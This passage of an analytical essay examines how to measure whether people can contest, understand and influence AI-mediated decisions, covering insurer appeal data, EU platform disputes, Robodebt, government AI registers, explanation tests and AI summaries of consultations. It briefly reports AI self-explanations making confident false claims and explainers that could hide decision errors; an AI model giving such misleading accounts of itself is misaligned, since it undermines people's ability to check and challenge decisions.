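The HHS Office of Inspector General found that naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests for nursing care, and that insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. LeadingAge's *Post-Acute Care Medicare Advantage Coalition Statement on OIG Reports* says such contractors "may deploy" algorithmic or AI-supported tools, but the coalition represents care providers, who benefit financially from fewer refusals. None of these figures separates refusals made with AI from the rest.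 To study AI's effect, regulators would need insurers to record its use for each request.

### What a high reversal rate can mean

A class action filed against UnitedHealth in 2023 alleges that naviHealth's prediction tool has an error rate of more than 90%, based on the share of refusals reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A reversal rate cannot establish the tool's error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused coverage.

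The reversal rate alone is weak evidence of how often insurers wrongly refused nursing care. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, to 99%, if all of those were wrong. People with strong cases and good records are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But a patient who is too ill to appeal may have an equally strong case.

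A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request might have lacked necessary documents. In 2018, insurers reversed nearly 6% of refusals after appeals, about twice the 3% that inspectors found to be both wrongful and reversed in their 2019 sample. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different insurers and periods, but it suggests that many appeals succeed because they add new evidence, or because insurers reverse refusals they could have defended.

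Insurers may reverse more refusals on appeal when upholding them would trigger outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025. They reversed 47% in Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes, and 43% in Marketplace plans, two markets without automatic review. Stronger outside review could therefore raise the reversal rate even if first decisions were no worse.

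The 67% for 2025 can't be compared directly with the 81% for 2024 because it covers only six large insurers and excludes urgent requests. The new reporting rules also don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so readers can't calculate from these figures what share of refusals the insurers reversed.

Reversal rates also vary by type of care. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing facilities, but only 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. An insurer's overall rate could therefore rise or fall with the kinds of care its members request.

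A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose an insurer starts using the same AI to advise on both first decisions and appeals. The AI would tend to repeat its mistakes, so the reversal rate might fall from 80% to 20% while the number of wrongful refusals stayed the same. The insurer could present the drop as evidence that its decisions had become more accurate. Regulators could test that claim by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of refusals each year, including those that nobody appealed.

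### Disputes with online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users several ways to challenge decisions about posts and accounts. When a platform removes a post, it must give reasons and disclose whether it used automation. Users can complain to the platform for free, and large platforms must not rely on software alone to handle complaints. Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the courts. They can challenge decisions to leave harmful posts up as well as decisions to remove posts, whereas most appeal systems accept appeals only from people whom a decision has directly harmed.

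Users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, according to European Commission figures cited in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The volume of complaints shows that many people will contest decisions when it takes little effort, but we cannot tell from these figures how many wrong decisions went uncontested.

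The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and found about half of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). When it could examine the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But in 72% of all its decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those default rulings as wins would raise users' success rate to 88%.

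The 59% also depends heavily on who brings disputes. About half of the cases the centre examined were complaints that a platform had left up hate speech. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases and 48% of the rest. If campaign groups reported less hate speech next year, the centre's overall rate could fall even if the platforms moderated as before.

Winning a dispute may not change the platform's decision, because the centre's rulings are not binding and platforms only have to engage with them in good faith. More than 5,000 people brought eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but the centre could examine fewer than 150 of these disputes. Most of the others could expect only a ruling by default. The centre says it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

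Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report better data from another body, User Rights, where two of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84% of the proceedings it concluded. But the share of users who got what they wanted, such as having a post restored, was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. For disputes like these, whether the institution carries out the decision needs to be another link in the chain, between winning and changing the rule.

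### Robodebt and the rule that stayed

A single dispute sometimes leads an insurer to fix a faulty rule. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes an insurer whose software denied payment for a cancer patient's radiation therapy because it had misread the dates of an approval. The provider disputed the denial with a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid and corrected the software. Another insurer's software wrongly treated a physical therapist as out of network. That insurer found the error only when the inspectors asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other requests.

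Australia's Robodebt scheme is a much larger case in which individual victories failed to change the rule. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with annual income records from the tax office. If the two did not match and the claimant did not supply other evidence, software divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt. The software used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it replaced checks that staff had made.

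The method was wrong for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would make it appear that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, including when she had no job. She would then owe money for benefits she had been entitled to. She would also have to disprove the debt herself, possibly with payslips from several years earlier.

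Claimants who went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The government did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions, whereas the first tier did not publish decisions on benefits. The government accepted the rulings for those claimants and kept using the method on everyone else.

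The method lost its legal backing only when claimants went to the Federal Court. In 2019 the government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato continued her case after the government dropped her debt too, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had been unlawful. By then it had used averaging to claim about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

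The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way would need a change in the law. People in government therefore already knew of the problem. The commission recommended publishing first-tier decisions that raise important legal questions, and requiring the department to identify and respond to them.

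Someone measuring contestability by success on appeal could have given the scheme a good score for almost its whole life. A better measure would be the time between a ruling against a rule and the end of that rule. In this case, the rule ended 32 months after Carney's first decision. An auditor could also count the new decisions the institution made under the rule in the meantime and check whether it reopened old ones. Settlements need separate attention, because an institution that settles whenever a case might set a precedent can have a very high reversal rate and never change its rule.

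### Complaints written with AI

AI may also make it easier for people to contest decisions. Some of the best evidence comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards complaints to financial firms and records their responses. In *Enhancing Human Persuasion With Large Language Models* (2023), Shin and Kim ran an AI-detection tool on more than 800,000 of them. Probable use of language models rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and complaints that were probably written with AI were more likely to obtain relief, such as a refund.

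People who used ChatGPT early may have differed from other complainants in ways that also helped them, and detection tools make mistakes. But Shin and Kim also ran experiments in which people found complaints more persuasive when ChatGPT had edited them. The practice has since spread. Liang and colleagues, in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), estimate that AI helped write about 18% of the text in financial complaints by late 2024.

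AI can make a complaint more persuasive without making it more justified. If a bank sets aside a fixed amount for refunds, AI could help one customer at the expense of another with a better claim. This advantage might disappear once most complaints are well written. Institutions that receive many more complaints may also use AI to sort or answer them, in which case one AI could write a complaint and another could process it without an official reading it.

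These studies also include only people who had already decided to complain, so they measure only AI's effect on winning. AI could matter more at the earlier steps, where most people drop out, by explaining a refusal letter, pointing out a possible ground for appeal or drafting an appeal that someone would otherwise never write. It can also mislead people, for example by inventing a legal rule. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, alleging that the company had never tested whether the "robot lawyer" it advertised performed as well as a human lawyer.

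A trial could measure how AI help affects the whole chain. An agency would offer the help to a random half of the people it refuses, and independent reviewers would check a sample of refusals in both groups to estimate how many were wrong. Suppose 1,000 people in each group were wrongly refused. Without help, 100 of them appeal and 80 win, as in the earlier example. With help, 200 appeal and 120 win, because some of the additional appeals are weakly argued. The success rate falls from 80% to 60%, but the agency corrects 12% of its wrongful refusals instead of 8%.

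## Tests of whether people understand AI-mediated decisions

Of the 1,000 wrongly refused people in the imaginary appeal chain, 800 dropped out before they saw any ground for a challenge. Better understanding might help them, but fairer hearings would not. They might need to know that AI played a part, why the decision went against them, or how the institution decides in general. A claimant may know that a model scored her request without knowing why the score was high, or know why the agency refused her without knowing what it would decide about her neighbour.

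| What a person might understand | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| That AI played a part | How often people correctly say whether AI was involved in their case, backed by audits of what the institution discloses |
| Why this decision came out as it did | How much an explanation improves their predictions about a changed version of the case |
| How the institution decides in general | How well they predict its decisions on a random sample of other people's cases |

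### Audits of disclosure

Governments disclose their use of AI mainly through public registers. British departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, including one on Universal Credit advances. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a total of 125 records. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, counted 133 in the middle of that year, and an undated GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, lists 155.

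Departments fill in almost all the fields that Das and Guha compared, but nobody knows how many records are missing. By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every tool they had identified by March 2025 as within the standard's scope. This leaves out tools they had not identified and the public bodies attached to departments. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use across central government. A team that wants funding for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record, which should reduce the number of missing records for new purchases.

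Pi, Li and Singh point out in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) that nobody outside the department has to verify a record. In 2022, the Hampshire and Thames Valley police published a record for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the record, and Pi and her colleagues learned only from another source that the tool was on hold.

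Ecologists have a method for estimating a total that nobody has counted. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of a second catch carry marks. For two lists of AI systems, the same reasoning gives

total ≈ (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / number of systems on both

Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European repository. Norway's inventory had 179 records and the repository had 65 Norwegian ones, with 48 in both. That overlap suggests a total of about 242 systems, of which the national inventory covers roughly three-quarters. For Britain, the lists had 133 and 135 records but only six in common, which would imply about 3,000 systems. The British estimate is too unreliable to use, because the method assumes that the lists are independent samples of the same population and that researchers recognise every match. Das and Guha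 warn that they may have missed some matches and that different definitions can cause low overlap. An auditor who compiled a second list with the same scope as the official one could use the method with more confidence.

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase on the previous year at 69%, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%. The percentages differ because GovExec uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while the Brookings figure implies about 2,100. Both measure growth in reported uses, which can differ from growth in actual use. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting.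 That rise is more than a quarter of the total increase measured from the Brookings baseline.

The inventories leave out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. They also have gaps that the rules do not allow. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the IRS's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said were contracted to help build criminal cases. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024.

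Agencies must give more detail about "high-impact" uses, including testing, monitoring and ways to appeal. They listed 445 such uses in 2025, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not, in many cases because they judged that the AI was not the principal basis. Under this test, an agency could exclude a system that advises an official on every case, even if the official nearly always follows the advice.

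A register can also score higher on completeness by requesting less information. Das and Guha found that American agencies filled in 55% of the available fields on average, while Singapore's register was 100% complete. But the American inventory had 21 of the fields they compared and Singapore's had eight, so a typical American record still held more information. The American inventory was also the only one with a field for appeals.

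A complete register would still not show that anyone knew about the AI in their own case. Members of the public whom the research firm BritainThinks asked about the British standard in 2021 wanted the information to be available, but they did not expect to look for it themselves and preferred experts and journalists to examine it for them. In Australia, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many agencies' statements would be hard for even a determined reader to find. In *Working in the open*, Britain's Government Digital Service describes an evaluation in March 2026 of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. The service analysed the records themselves, a method that can show whether they are clear but not whether anyone has learned from them.

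A survey could measure awareness directly by asking people with recent decisions whether AI played a part, then checking their answers against the agency's files. It would need to include people whose cases involved no AI. Suppose 60% of people whose cases a model scored say AI played a part, but 45% of people whose cases involved no AI say the same. Most of the apparent awareness is then a general suspicion that computers make these decisions, and the 15-point difference is a better measure than the 60%.

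### Predicting a changed case

Asking people whether they understand a decision mostly measures their confidence. Researchers instead test simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a system's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given case, while in counterfactual simulation she sees one case and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that case.

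*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a protocol for isolating the effect of an explanation. The predictor sees the original case, the system's answer and the altered case, makes a prediction, then receives the explanation and predicts again. People may do better on the second attempt simply because they have had longer to think, so a study of people should include a group that predicts twice without an explanation.

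Suppose a bank would approve 70% of the altered applications in such a test. Someone who always guesses "approved" would score 70%. If people who read the bank's explanations score 72%, they gain only 2 of a possible 30 points. The bank could truthfully advertise that its customers can predict 72% of its decisions, even though its explanations taught them almost nothing. A 2-point difference would barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, even with 4,000 predictions in each of two groups. Testers can make the scores easier to interpret by choosing altered applications so that the bank would approve exactly half, which means guessing scores 50%.

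Experiments with lay people show that explanations can help, but that people judge poorly how much they help. Warren, Keane and Byrne's *Features of Explainability* (2022) had 127 volunteers predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, and others saw causal ones, which give the reason for it. Participants predicted more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with none, but no more accurately than with causal ones. Yet they found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more. An agency that chose the format of its decision letters by customer satisfaction could therefore pick one that people like but that doesn't help them understand the decisions any better.

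Predicting a system's output is also different from noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to use models that estimated New York apartment prices. Participants who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs predicted its output best. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at spotting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had more information to take in. Spotting errors may matter more than predicting output to a person affected by a decision.

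The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. Someone whose bank has refused her a mortgage has more reason to study the letter and to distrust it.

Since experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models as the predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a capable model might work out the answer to the altered case without using the explanation. Its score would then be weak evidence of what a person would learn from the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human and AI predictors, so researchers can check one against the other.

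Tests with AI predictors can still reveal bad explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own behaviour helped five AI predictors of varying ability predict that behaviour. The original models' explanations did not improve predictions. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If people react similarly, an institution could make its decisions harder to understand by adding fluent explanations.

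### Where counterfactual explanations fall short

An explanation such as "Had your income been higher, we would have approved your loan" is easy to understand, and a bank can generate it without revealing how its model works. Huang and Grote argue that such explanations are often a poor basis for contesting a decision, especially when the error lies outside the model's logic.

In one of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage applicant because its records overstate her debt. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of income. She earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,200, or 30%, but her file lists payments of 2,000. The bank could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with an income of 5,000, which would give her no reason to suspect a mistake. If it told her instead that it would have approved her with payments of 1,600 or less, she would see the problem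 immediately, since she pays only 1,200. Both explanations are correct and would help her predict what the model does with other inputs, so a simulatability test could give full marks to the one that doesn't reveal the error. Showing her the file would be a simpler and more reliable way to reveal it.

A model can also learn a pattern that is sound in general but wrong for a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron in the body, so the reasoning does not apply to him. The explanation "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would be low" helps him only if he knows how a vegan diet and thalassaemia each affect iron levels and connects the two.

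Most refusals have many true counterfactual explanations, and the institution can give one that points to the applicant's shortcomings while leaving out one that points to discrimination. Giving every relevant explanation soon becomes impractical, because characteristics can matter in combination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of ten such characteristics would take 1,023 tests.

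Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. The institution would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers could expose private data or allow someone to copy the model. Researchers could test this proposal by planting errors in fictional files and asking volunteers to find them. If 10% of volunteers found the error with one counterfactual explanation, 40% with five questions of their own and 80% after seeing the file, an agency could use the results to decide which of the three to fund.

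### The right to an explanation

European law provides a standard for judging explanations. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR entitles such a person to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

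The court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so Huang and Grote's objections apply. The customer's separate right to a copy of their personal data partly makes up for this, because a customer can spot a wrong figure in the file without a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI's role in a decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an institution bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus has delayed the main rules for high-risk systems. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions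 are narrower in one respect, because Article 86 can also apply when an official makes the final decision with an AI's advice.

Neither law specifies how well people must understand an explanation, but researchers could turn the requirements into questions for people who have received one. They could ask whether the AI decided, recommended or chose which cases an official would see, what the main reasons for the result were, and which of five listed changes would have reversed it. A comparison group that had received only the result would answer the same questions. If the explanation improved scores by only 2 points, it would be hard to call it meaningful, even if it satisfied a lawyer.

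### Legal complexity as a proxy

Researchers could test how well people understand a whole institution by showing them a random sample of anonymised cases and asking what the institution decided. Almost no such tests exist, but the text of the law is free and goes back centuries, so researchers can use the complexity of the rules as a rough proxy for how hard an institution is to understand.

Katz and Bommarito's *Measuring the Complexity of the Law* (2014) compared parts of the United States Code by their structure, their language and their links to one another. The simplest measure is length in words. Cross-references matter because a short section can be impossible to apply alone. If a rule refers to three other sections, and each of those refers to three more, a reader may need 13 sections to answer one question. To measure how varied the vocabulary is, researchers can use entropy:

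H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is each distinct word's share of the text, and the sum runs over all distinct words. A text that used 16 distinct words equally often would score 4 bits, and one that used 1,024 equally often would score 10. The measure doesn't account for whether the words are familiar, so it works best alongside a count of rare words.

The law was becoming more complex well before language models arrived. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) found that federal statutes in the United States and Germany became substantially larger and more interconnected between 1994 and 2018, mainly because the welfare state expanded. *So Much for Plain Language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) compared laws passed by Congress with other kinds of English. It found that most of the features that make legal prose hard to follow, such as long sentences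 with clauses buried in the middle, had not meaningfully declined despite some fifty years of campaigning for plain language. To show that AI is making laws more complicated, a study would therefore need to find that their complexity is growing faster than before.

A longer law can be easier to predict if the extra words settle doubtful cases. "The agency may refuse any request it considers suspicious" is nine words, but it gives a claimant almost no way to predict a decision. AI makes length an even worse guide to predictability, because an institution can move its real criteria out of the law and into a model. No statute contains the threshold at which DWP's model sends a request for an advance to an official, so measuring the benefit regulations would miss it.

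Complexity can also rise while the law becomes easier to use. Suppose a benefit law doubles in length over ten years, and researchers regularly ask people which of 20 fictional claimants qualify. People's accuracy without help falls from 65% to 55%, but by the end of the decade they get 90% right with an AI. A complexity measure would suggest that the law had become harder to understand, even though people with an AI understand it better than people did before. AI help may itself encourage complexity, since drafters have less reason to keep a law short if they expect everyone to read it through an AI. Officials need help with the law too. In an answer to Parliament published by Parallel Parliament in June 2026, Britain's attorney general described an AI tool that the government had developed to find duties to report and consult in its own laws.

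### Does understanding through an AI count?

Understanding that people reach with an AI's help arguably counts as understanding, because hardly anyone understood the law unaided before. Claimants asked advice charities, and companies asked lawyers. A woman who learns from a chatbot why the agency refused her claim, and then sends the missing payslip, has understood what she needed to. A test that forbade AI help would also ignore some of the people who gain most from that help, such as those who read the official language poorly.

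The other answer is that she may only be repeating what the AI told her. If the explanation is wrong, she cannot tell. If the agency supplies the explainer, or the explainer runs on the same model as the decision system, the explanation may leave out the mistake in the decision. Lawyers make mistakes too, but they owe duties to their clients, and a second lawyer will often make different mistakes.

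The right test depends on its purpose. A claimant who has until Friday to appeal needs to be able to act correctly with the help she has. For citizens deciding whether an agency should keep its AI, it matters more that enough people could notice if the explanations became misleading. Researchers can measure both abilities by testing people without AI, with a reliable AI, and with one they have altered to give wrong answers on some cases. If people score 55% unaided and 90% with the reliable AI, but only 20% on the cases where the altered AI is wrong, they are repeating the AI's answers.

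Even someone who understands a decision completely may know little about the choices behind it. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on human oversight concentrates on the judge, doctor or caseworker, and asks instead whether the person affected still has room to "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. "Opting" is the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for knowingly taking up a life-changing choice rather than drifting into it. Ji worries that an AI can make drifting look like opting by presenting a ranked path as the realistic or responsible one before the person has worked out what she wants. Advice on how to get a better result next time comes too late to help, because it assumes she wants the result the system offers.

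Suppose a job centre's AI shows an unemployed woman three of the 12 training courses open to her and explains why each suits her. She could predict its ranking perfectly and still not know that the other nine exist. Ji offers a philosophical argument rather than data, and accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people aspire to. A caseworker might also have mentioned only three courses. To find out what difference the AI makes, the job centre could randomly assign people to see its three suggestions, a caseworker's three suggestions or the full list. It could then compare which courses people choose and ask them a year later whether they would choose the same one again.

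## Whether citizens' input survives AI processing

People who cannot change a decision about themselves can still try to change the rules behind it. One way is to answer a public consultation, in which a government publishes a proposal and invites comments before deciding. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors used to read the responses, but increasingly a language model sorts them first, so what ministers learn about public opinion depends partly on the sorting.

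### How Consult sorts responses

The Incubator for AI, a British government team, built a tool called Consult for this work. Consult drafts a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and Consult then assigns themes to every response. Officials see how many responses mention each theme and can open the originals. *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in around two hours. According to *Innovation and prototyping*, a page of the government's digital roadmap, Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and all central departments should get access from 2027.

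Evaluators use an F1 score to compare the tool's themes with a human reviewer's. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the tool misses themes or wrongly adds them. If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns only A and B, the score is 0.8.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) describes the first live test of Consult, on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. The Department for Work and Pensions later tested Consult on 87,738 responses about reforming health and disability benefits, with 125 reviewers. The Department for Transport has its own tool, developed with the Alan Turing Institute. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (Department for Transport, 2025) covers tests in which reviewers saw the AI's answer and tests in which they did not.

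| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's themes first? | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| Transport tool, earlier human-coded data | No | 0.75 |

The transport figures suggest that reviewers who see the AI's answer tend to accept it, although the two tests used different consultations. Reviewers of the benefits consultation spent a median of 19 seconds on each response.

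The scores in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers the benefits consultation, support the claim that Consult is roughly comparable to human coders, but they vary too much with the test conditions to show that it is better. *Consult Evaluation* stresses that Consult agreed with a reviewer more than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.82 against 0.71). These figures come from different phases of the test, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. For responses submitted through a campaign website, evaluators made both comparisons on the same sample, and Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult's score on campaign responses rose to 0.86.

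### What happens to unusual arguments

Average agreement depends mostly on common themes, so it can be high even if the tool loses rare ones. In the Scottish test, Consult could label a response "Other" if it raised something outside the list of themes. Consult used that label 47 times, and the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or a way to record a negative tone, but others marked themes missing from the list. Reviewers later noticed that most of these themes had been on Consult's longer draft list, so they were lost when the list was shortened.

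Makinson and colleagues report that such differences barely affected the ranking of themes, which they treat as the main influence on policy. But on the question they use as an illustration, the top two themes swapped places after review. Consult had counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, and the reviewed counts were 250 and 329.

The benefits evaluation excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses from its ranking check, because small changes in their counts can move them several places. This is statistically reasonable, but an objection raised by 2% of respondents could disappear without affecting the result. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", which the Incubator for AI takes as reassurance that no common theme was missing. In a consultation with 10,000 responses, 4.5% would be 450 responses, enough to include all 200 that raised such an objection.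 The evaluation also found that Consult performed about equally well for disabled and non-disabled respondents, but this doesn't show whether it keeps their unusual arguments.

Manual analysis loses rare arguments too. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If 2% of people raised an objection, a random sample of 100 responses would contain only two examples of it on average, and there is a 13% chance that it would contain none. An AI that reads every response could therefore do better than people, and the transport tool looks specifically for rare themes. In the test where reviewers did not see the tool's output, it found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found.

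Independent studies show that results depend heavily on the choice of model. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 91% to 96% accuracy. But when they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers grouped similar labels. When the models chose from a fixed list of 17 categories, they agreed on 30%. One convenience store worker wrote that the rule would burden shops and make perishable food spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are fair, but an official looking for evidence about waste would find the comment only under Gemini's.

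*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising 1,000 opinions at a time. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well a summary represented each opinion. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought they held a minority view scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. A gap of 0.08 is large, since the best and worst of the 18 models differed by less than 0.1 in overall quality. However, the scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings.

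According to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), Greater Cambridge's planning service uses an AI to summarise each comment as a resident submits it, and the resident can amend the summary before it goes to the councils. This would let residents correct a misreading of their own comments, but it would not reveal whether an accurate summary was left out when another step combined thousands of them.

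### The deletion test

Suppose 10,000 people respond to a consultation and 200 of them raise a distinct objection. A researcher can remove those 200 responses, rerun the AI summary and check whether it changes. If it doesn't, those people had no influence at that stage. This test measures counterfactual impact directly, which is rarely possible with a human reader.

Language models can produce different summaries from the same input, so a single rerun is weak evidence. The researcher could produce 20 summaries with the 200 responses and 20 without them, then count how many in each set mention the objection.

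| Summaries that mention the objection, with the 200 responses | Without them | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The responses had a large effect |
| 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | The model would usually have raised the point anyway |
| 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Unclear, more runs needed |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | No sign that the responses got the objection into the summary |

In the second row, the 200 people would see their objection in the summary and reasonably conclude that someone had listened, although their responses made almost no difference. In the third row, all three mentions would fall in the first group about 12% of the time even if the responses had no effect.

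*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide whether a piece of information influenced a model's answer. The information counts as influential if the model gives the answer it supports when the information is present, but at most once in four runs without it. If the answer appears in three or four of those runs, the information counts as not influential, and cases with two are left unscored. With only four runs, a model that gave the answer half the time with or without the information would be wrongly counted as influenced in about 16% of cases. With 20 runs and the same proportional cutoffs, the figure would be about 1%.

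Removing any 200 responses might change a summary slightly, so the researcher also needs to remove 200 others at random. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) shows the value of this control. It keeps a summary fixed, removes a fact from the source document, and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. This measure separated summaries that included a fact from those that omitted it with scores of 0.73 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting unrelated text scored about 0.5. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the measure, and correcting for this reduced the scores of a closely related version to about 0.6. A careful deletion test would therefore include a version that rewords the 200 objections instead of removing them, to check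 that the summary responds to people's arguments and not their phrasing.

The test can also show how many people must raise an objection for it to appear in the summary. Removing one of the 200 would probably change nothing, because 199 others made the same point, so the researcher could remove 50, then 100, then 150. If the objection appears in most summaries when 200 people raise it but in almost none when 100 do, the threshold lies between those numbers. The threshold might be different for another model, so a department that switched models would need to repeat the test.

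### From a changed summary to a changed policy

The deletion test covers only the summary, not the policy decision. A minister can read about an objection and reject it, perhaps for good reasons, or may have made up her mind before the consultation opened. People the summary leaves out can influence policy in other ways, for example if their union meets the minister.

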